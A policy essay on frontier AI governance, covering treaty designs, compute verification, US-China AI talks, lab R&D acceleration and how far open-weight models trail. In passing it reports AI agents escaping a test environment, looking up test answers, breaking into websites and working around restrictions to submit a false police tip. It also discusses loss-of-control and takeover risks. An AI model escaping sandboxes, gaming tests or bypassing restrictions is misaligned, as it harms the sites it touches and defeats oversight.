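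In a June interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht proposed that countries trade computing power for access to models. A country would offer a site where a company could have a gigawatt data center running within one to two years. In return, the company would promise local customers the same models that American customers get. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to agreements with the US government, which had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. A company that needed the data center would also have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions. Chatham House suggests a similar exchange for countries that control another scarce input, as the Netherlands does through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

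The interviewer asked whether the ban on Fable 5 had shown how fragile promises of equal access were. Leicht replied that American customers had lost the model too, so access was still equal. That is true, but it doesn't help a hospital that depended on the model. A promise of equal treatment protects a country better from economic disadvantage than from a security emergency, when Washington is most likely to withdraw a model from everyone. Leicht thinks allies would also have to adopt common security standards to get access to the most sensitive models. Those standards would probably come from the US government and cover companies' ties to China.

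The most ambitious option is for allies to build their own frontier model. Leicht put the cost at about $500 billion over four years, shared among countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and members of the EU. He thinks only this would guarantee them continued access, but doubts that any treasury would pay. The project would have no clear buyers for its model, and the United States could press the participating countries to stop.

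A cheaper project might publish an open-weight model that stayed about four months behind the leaders. Leicht rejects this because terrorists would get a dangerous capability four months after it first appeared. The project would help countries gain access but leave them less time to prepare their defenses. A closed allied model would avoid that problem, but it seems a very expensive way to protect hospitals, which need help with patches and old equipment no matter who builds the model.

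### Biological threats

Defenders can send a single software patch to millions of computers at almost no cost, but medicine has no equivalent. A model might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. An attacker who needed only one working pathogen could gain more from the same model than defenders would. Toner thinks the newest models can help defend against what older ones make possible, but only to some extent and in some cases.

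Much of the buffer period for one biological danger may already have passed. OpenAI reported that several tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner treated this as the point when preparation should start. SaferAI later found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tested biology tasks that had both harmful and legitimate uses, though that doesn't show how much the model would help a novice. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* explains that when someone runs a model on their own hardware, no provider can notice misuse or enforce a guardrail.

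Once a model has spread, defenders can still control access to the materials for an attack. A would-be attacker who gets good advice from a model may need to order synthetic DNA, and a supplier can screen the order without knowing which model gave the advice. Screening is cheap compared with a new vaccine, though one careless supplier in any country can undo much of its benefit. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring cost more, but they would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so a government can justify them even if it doubts the forecasts about AI.

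Toner doesn't promise that any of this will be enough. She would be pessimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

### Loss of control inside a developer

Other countries have no time to prepare for a model that escapes before its release. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that two OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, including a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. They found a flaw in their test environment, escaped, and searched for the answers to the tests they were taking. Hugging Face could not have prepared for the unreleased model, because its abilities were not yet public.

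Its staff nevertheless detected and stopped the attack. Defenses against criminals can also work against an escaped AI agent, at least while the agent isn't far more capable than the people and software defending against it. This is a good reason to build these defenses before anyone knows which threat will come first.

Relying on them against a much stronger system would be unwise. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because societies have often adapted to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control, but their example is a gradual one in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for the most important decisions and removing AI systems that make harmful ones. A bank or a ministry can adopt such rules for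 the AI it uses, but the rules would not keep an unreleased model inside a developer's test environment.

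## The case for an international agreement

People who want an international agreement point out that a government can supervise domestic developers' tests but not those of foreign developers. If the United States restrains its developers and China does not, Americans are still exposed to Chinese models, and people in other countries are exposed to models from both.

Suppose that AI development in each of the two countries carries an independent 5% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If one country eliminates the risk from its own development, both still face a 5% risk. That country bears the whole burden of its rules, but its rival benefits equally from the lower risk. Each government may therefore prefer to wait for the other to act. An agreement lets each one make its restraint conditional on the other's.

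The real risks are neither equal nor independent, but harm already crosses borders. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Neither the German nor the Australian government could have inspected OpenAI's systems beforehand.

### Two countries, a club or a global agency

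The United States and China could make an agreement alone. They have nearly all the computing power used for notable models, and two governments can settle terms more easily than 190. The usual precedent is START, the series of treaties under which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a hypothetical agreement of this kind, in which the two countries would decommission a data center and each side could check.

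Such an agreement could contain anything from a duty to report accidents to a ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is at the strict end. It aims to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and advises against smaller steps that would only preserve the option of stopping it later. Whether strict or mild, an agreement would leave other countries free to host a developer who wanted to escape the rules, unless Washington and Beijing also used their control of chips and computing services to prevent this.

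A club could start with more countries and weaker commitments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialized chips. Aviation works somewhat like this. A UN agency sets standards for how countries supervise their airlines, and the United States doesn't let airlines open new US routes if their home country falls short.

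Certification would discourage developers from moving to countries with lax rules, because they would lose their customers in the club. The organization also would not have to inspect every laboratory, because national regulators would do that. However, the club would need to be large. Without the United States, it would have to shut out American software to enforce its rules, which would hurt its members more than it would hurt American companies. Customs officials would also struggle to tell which products had uncertified AI somewhere in their supply chains, because AI now writes so much ordinary software.

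The most ambitious design copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would similarly spread the benefits of AI and monitor whether countries were properly regulating frontier training. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency leverage, because a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips.

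Belfield would build this in stages. The agency would first evaluate frontier models and develop safeguards with the existing network of government AI institutes, and only later monitor compliance and try out data center inspections. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less centralized version, in which that network would oversee audits of any model trained above a compute threshold and of its developer's security and management.

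Chips offer more leverage than uranium in one respect. Belfield notes that each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But chips offer the least leverage over China, the country that matters most. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy while it builds up its own production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, but the promise of foreign chips is still a weaker incentive for a government that has decided not to depend on them.

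### What inspectors would have to check

Any agreement that limits development needs a way to catch cheating. Inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, and whether anyone is using a large group of them for an undeclared training run.

The biggest data centers are the easiest to monitor. Belfield expected the largest training run possible by 2030 to need about five gigawatts, the output of a very large nuclear power plant. No country could hide such a site from satellites, and Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of the largest sites from satellite images and public records.

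A run that only just crosses the usual legal threshold is much harder to find. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data center. A satellite image can't show whether the building is training a model or storing holiday photographs.

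Counting chips is no more exact. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China is enough for about 45 such runs at once. Belfield suggests giving each new advanced chip a unique identity, recording every sale in a registry and auditing owners at random. A registry would work well for chips not yet sold, if Chinese manufacturers took part, but the unregistered chips already sold would take years to wear out or become obsolete.

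The hardest task is to find out what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, which protects trade secrets. For the same reason, the method can't by itself distinguish training from serving customers, so inspectors would have to compare the results with the owner's records. Belfield accepts that the whole design would lose much of its value if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power or to spread a training run over many small sites.

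At present, governments could confirm that the largest sites exist and roughly estimate chip stocks, but they would mostly have to trust each other about training. Chatham House argues that China can't accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. American companies would hardly welcome such a treaty either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led jointly from Beijing and Cambridge, found most of the 24 countries it examined weak on verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Still, the report recommends joint work on checking safety commitments, and its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, so the idea can at least be discussed in China.

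### Where diplomacy stands

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power over developers. On November 23, at a conference in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported. He suggested starting with common safety standards, a risk assessment system and minimum requirements for independent oversight, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*.

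The word "principles-based" suggests something much looser than an inspectorate. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, about eleven months before the deadline, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet it. Because the UN usually works by consensus, Chatham House expects its negotiations to produce only what the least willing members can accept.

France has tried a smaller group. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A club can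 begin without its most important members, but this one has no standards for certifying anyone. China had already formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Two rival clubs that each certify their own members would not close the gap between the two developer jurisdictions.

According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump said at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred word for AI. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. His opposition to global rules leaves room for deals with one other government, and his administration has been making them with China.

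Talks between the United States and China began under President Biden. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said the Chinese naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in talks until the spring of 2026, when Mythos alarmed both governments.

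In September, US and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue under their countries' trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Bessent later said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report in the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

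Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement after the talks included this. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27.

The incident channel is modest, but it still requires much domestic work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be one likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said September's results may already be close to the most that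 relations between the two countries allow.

Placing the dialogue inside the trade talks gives it senior attention, because Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both. It also ties AI safety to a trade truce that runs only until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the warnings when relations are worst.

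### How long treaties take

Even willing governments negotiate slowly. The table gives the time from a recognizable starting point until each agreement entered into force.

| Agreement | Counted from | In force | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | American and Soviet drafts, June 1966 | October 1967 | 16 months |
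| Washington Naval Treaty | Opening of the conference, November 1921 | August 1923 | 21 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | First negotiating session, December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| IAEA statute | Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | First American draft, August 1965 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
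| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | Mandate to negotiate, April 1995 | February 2005 | 9 years 10 months |
| START I | Opening of talks, June 1982 | December 1994 | 12 years 5 months |

Half of these agreements took more than three years, the whole period in Christiano's warning. The starting points also understate the delay. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, twelve years before the Montreal negotiations opened. Even the quickest agreement took 184 days, while GLM-5.2 followed Mythos after 70. Washington and Beijing took 171 days from the Mythos announcement just to agree to set up an incident channel.

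Like an if-then rule in national law, a treaty would therefore have to be in force before the dangerous model exists.

Supporters reply that negotiators can partly avoid what made the slow cases slow. Under the notification convention, governments only had to tell others about an accident. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had put one there, so neither side had to scrap anything. The naval treaty did require countries to scrap battleships, but battleships are easy to count, and the countries signed within three months of starting talks. START I required intrusive inspections of weapons that each side wanted to hide. By this reasoning, an agreement to report incidents could come quickly, while limits on training would take longer, as START I did, until verification improves.

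Negotiators can also work in two steps. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines framework conventions, in which countries first agree on general aims and institutions, and then add detailed protocols. The ozone agreements followed this pattern, with a general convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Members of the protocol can also tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and such a change binds all members about six months after they are notified. An AI treaty could let its members revise compute thresholds in the same way. The danger is that countries complete the first step and never agree on the second.

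### Waiting for a crisis

Some researchers doubt that better design will help until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), written for Chatham House about a week before the Mythos announcement, argued that coordination on frontier AI was close to impossible under current conditions. It argued that the United States has no reason to accept by treaty what it could do by domestic law, that China won't open its laboratories, and that other countries want access to AI more than they want rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, such as a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over a system.

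They cite two crises that led to lasting rules. Chernobyl led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. They also cite COVID-19 as a warning that the global response to a crisis can be disjointed. They conclude that crises lead to durable rules when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They therefore recommend that governments draft treaties that can be adopted quickly, with agreed red lines, and give their AI institutes formal emergency powers. Chatham House adds that international organizations can prepare procedures for cross-border incidents without waiting for a treaty.

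The history only partly supports the claim that international agreement comes "only after a crisis". The Outer Space Treaty came before the danger it dealt with, and an alarming AI model was enough to revive talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026 without a disaster. However, those talks have produced a promise of a hotline rather than limits on development, so most of the Chatham House argument still stands.

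A year earlier, Leicht had made a similar case in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, which argues against creating treaties and institutions before a powerful AI system exists. He thinks governments differ too much in how seriously they take AI, and he cites their muted reaction when the United States sorted them into tiers for buying chips. A government that understood the stakes would have fought over its tier. He also expects governments to change their minds during the negotiations. Officials who start with deepfakes and jobs may end up facing questions of military power, and by then presidents will have taken over the talks and will have little reason to honor junior officials' compromises. The EU AI Act nearly failed for this reason.

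He instead expects narrow, transactional deals made in reaction to events. His favorite example is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program, which dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support. He wants experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders can use at a late-night summit, and to teach likely mediators such as Switzerland, Qatar and India about AI before their help is needed.

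Leicht wrote this in March 2025, and the diplomacy since then fits his description well. The incident channel is narrow, and two leaders agreed on it in response to a particular model. But his advice leaves out the earlier institution-building that the Iran deal also relied on. IAEA inspectors could check Iran's promises because governments had founded the agency almost sixty years earlier. AI has no comparable body, and diplomats can't train inspectors or build a chip registry quickly. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) therefore calls for an international AI agency now.

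The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Chatham House also wants institutions in place before the crisis, and a technical body that practiced inspections in a few willing countries would serve all these plans. It would require far less political capital than a treaty to limit training, and it would show whether verification works before anyone had to rely on it. But it could not protect anyone if the first crisis were an AI takeover of the kind Christiano describes. A plan that depends on learning from a disaster works only if governments can still act afterward, as they could after Chernobyl, when they met in Vienna five months later and signed a convention.

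## How much time passes between a new capability and its spread

The time a government has to act, before or after a crisis, depends on how long only a few actors have a dangerous capability. That period is the time the developer keeps the model internal, which was at least 42 days for Claude Mythos Preview, plus the lag between the model's release and the capability's wider spread. Estimates of that lag for models in general range from three to ten months.

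### The pace of research inside the developers

A few weeks of internal use matter more if the developer is improving its models quickly. The best evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its researchers interviewed about 15 people and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, employee surveys, and figures on computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

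Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's report, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index combines many benchmark scores into one number, adjusting for the difficulty of each test. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. People still direct the research, and Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that no AI system can yet design its own successor unaided, but that this could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

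The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more data.

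Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's word. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported, although the companies give it free use of their models.

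Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so an engineer who writes code faster may still have to wait for chips. METR (2026) guessed roughly in July that research as a whole would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If that is right, a real twelvefold gain should have more than doubled the pace. The employees are probably overestimating, or counting code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

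Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for this kind of acceleration at a doubling. When the company announced Mythos Preview in April, it put the speed-up "well short of" that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that AI was speeding up the staff's work by a factor of about 1.55. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up but put it below a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but called it plausible that they had already crossed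 the company's early warning threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company had gone from "well short" to "met" in seven months, and a government relying on the public August report would not have known how close it was.

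OpenAI also reports that AI is doing more of its research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that AI agents ran for a total of 3.1 days for each day a researcher worked, but notes that this doesn't mean 3.1 times as much science. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown too. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

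Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it measured the rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave an impression. The acceleration may be real at Anthropic and much weaker elsewhere, which would also help explain why METR's figure falls when it includes other companies.

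If Anthropic has doubled its pace, six weeks of internal use now cover as much progress as 12 weeks did before October 2025. Some models also stay internal for longer than Mythos Preview did. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that Anthropic built in the past six months. The first finished training in July and had been inside the company for over three months when METR published its assessment. A longer internal period gives a government more warning only if the developer has to disclose the model. It also makes progress harder to see from outside. thezvi notes that anyone who looks only at released models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend.

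### Harm before release

An unreleased model can affect people outside the company that developed it. The clearest case is the July breach of Hugging Face by two models, one of which OpenAI had not yet released. METR later conducted a brief independent investigation of the agents' behavior.

Anthropic looked for similar cases internally and reported on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

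In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so this was a failure of testing rather than a sign of a new capability. The delay still matters because it was longer than Mythos Preview's 42 days of internal use. A government that depends on a developer's reports can't respond until the developer notices what its model has done.

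### How far open-weight models trail

Once a model is public, evaluators can measure how long other models take to match it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a software flaw or breaking encryption. A data analyst with little security training could typically solve 18 of the tasks, while eight would normally require someone with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were the best at hacking among the models released four months before it. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched a closed model that was five months older.

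AISI then tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so these results don't show what would happen at a well-defended company. AISI also had fewer networks to test on than narrow tasks, and it treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results.

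Together the two tests give a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use, a difference that a capability lag measured in months doesn't capture. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

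CAISI, the American government's testing center, reached a similar result for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Overall, the model was close to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

Epoch AI tracks the lag over time and across more subjects. On its general index, open-weight models trailed by an average of three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the figure in May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has newer results for particular skills. In hacking, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure in October, lagged by six to seven months.

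| Published | Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
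| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the measurements differ

Much depends on which tests an evaluator picks. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same benchmarks, and the difference between them almost disappears on the easier ones:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
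|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| High school competition mathematics | 97.8% | 95.0% |

Once two models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable. An index with many old tests will therefore understate the lag. Models can still improve on the hacking and software tests, which also measure skills more closely related to the dangers that governments worry about.

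A single model's score is uncertain too. Epoch AI scores the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the central scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Averages over several models are steadier, but a change in the measured lag from three months to four is still weak evidence that the lag has grown.

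Release dates can also understate the gap between developers. Evaluators usually count from the day a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have used it for weeks or months by then. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) suggests that American companies' more thorough safety testing could hide about another month of their lead. More of the lead is hidden when companies hold back their strongest models. If Anthropic has three unreleased models that are better than anything on sale, a comparison with its public models understates how far behind everyone else is. This matters a great deal to a government trying to judge how dangerous the next release will be, but much less to a hospital, which has to defend itself against the models attackers can get.

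The direction of the comparison also affects the answer. Most published figures look backward and measure how long ago the best closed model was where the best open-weight model is now. A government that has just learned of a new capability needs the forward-looking figure, which is how long open-weight models will take to reach today's best. Suppose the two are *G* points apart on an index, closed models gain *c* points a year, and open-weight models gain *w*. Then, in years,

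backward-looking lag = *G* / *c*, and forward-looking lag = *G* / *w*.

A lag can be measured as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two figures are equal only if both improve at the same rate. By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year on the Epoch index in July, and Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was gaining 13.8. At those rates, an eight-point gap would mean that Anthropic was at Moonshot's current level just under four months ago, and that Moonshot would need about seven months to reach Anthropic's. If Anthropic is now accelerating, published lags probably understate how long its newest capabilities will take to spread.

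AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking was shrinking, but Epoch AI found a longer lag in October. This may be partly because the models that GLM-5.2 had matched came out before the April jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest AISI had ever seen. AISI warned in July that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. If the April models were harder to imitate, that could explain the longer lag, but two evaluators using different tests on a few models can't settle whether they were.

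### The lag between American and Chinese models

The lag between American and Chinese models is separate from the open-weight lag, even though the same models often appear in both comparisons. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI and Google have also published weaker ones, and Alibaba offers some of its models only as a service. If Beijing told Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, open-weight models would fall further behind, but Chinese models would not. The open-weight lag indicates when criminals anywhere can run a capability on their own computers, while the national lag indicates how long American rules alone can cover every company that has it.

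scaling01 measured the national lag for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16. On the Epoch index, using a preliminary score, Kimi K3 fell between two OpenAI models released in February and March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis puts the same model only about 1.5 months behind. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are useful at work and which Chinese developers have concentrated on.

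Kimi K3 looked even better on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, beating Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or chemistry. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

If the trends up to July continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the Epoch index. For questions about danger, the estimate of four to five months is more believable because it comes from a broader set of tests and accounts for their difficulty. A direct test of hacking or biology skills would be better than either index.

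### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

The shortest recorded lag for Mythos Preview is 70 days. This figure depends on reports that GLM-5.2, with some extra prompting, could match Mythos Preview at finding bugs. Later evaluations don't support a broader match. In CAISI's test of turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already generally available. Both results may be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

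Newer models came closer to Mythos Preview but did not match it. Kimi K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index was 155.5, while scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at about 161 by converting Anthropic's figures. GLM-5.3 was released at the end of the summer, and its lag of six to seven months suggests that it matched the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

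The evidence therefore suggests that no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview overall by October. If that was still true on December 5, the lag had reached 242 days, or nearly eight months. scaling01's central forecast had Chinese models reaching the same general score on March 7, 2027, though the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai pointed to late December 2026. Both dates fit Anthropic's prediction in June that comparable models were six to 12 months away. The forecasts assume linear progress and do not cover whether the developer will publish the weights.

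Part of the damage from better hacking models can arrive well before an open-weight model equals the best closed one. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The fixes were already public in the browser's source code, and each one showed where the flaw was. The model succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once.

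For hacking, a lag of six to seven months plus 42 days of internal use gives a government about seven and a half to eight and a half months to respond, but only if it knows of the model from the start. Even that is less time than most legislatures need.

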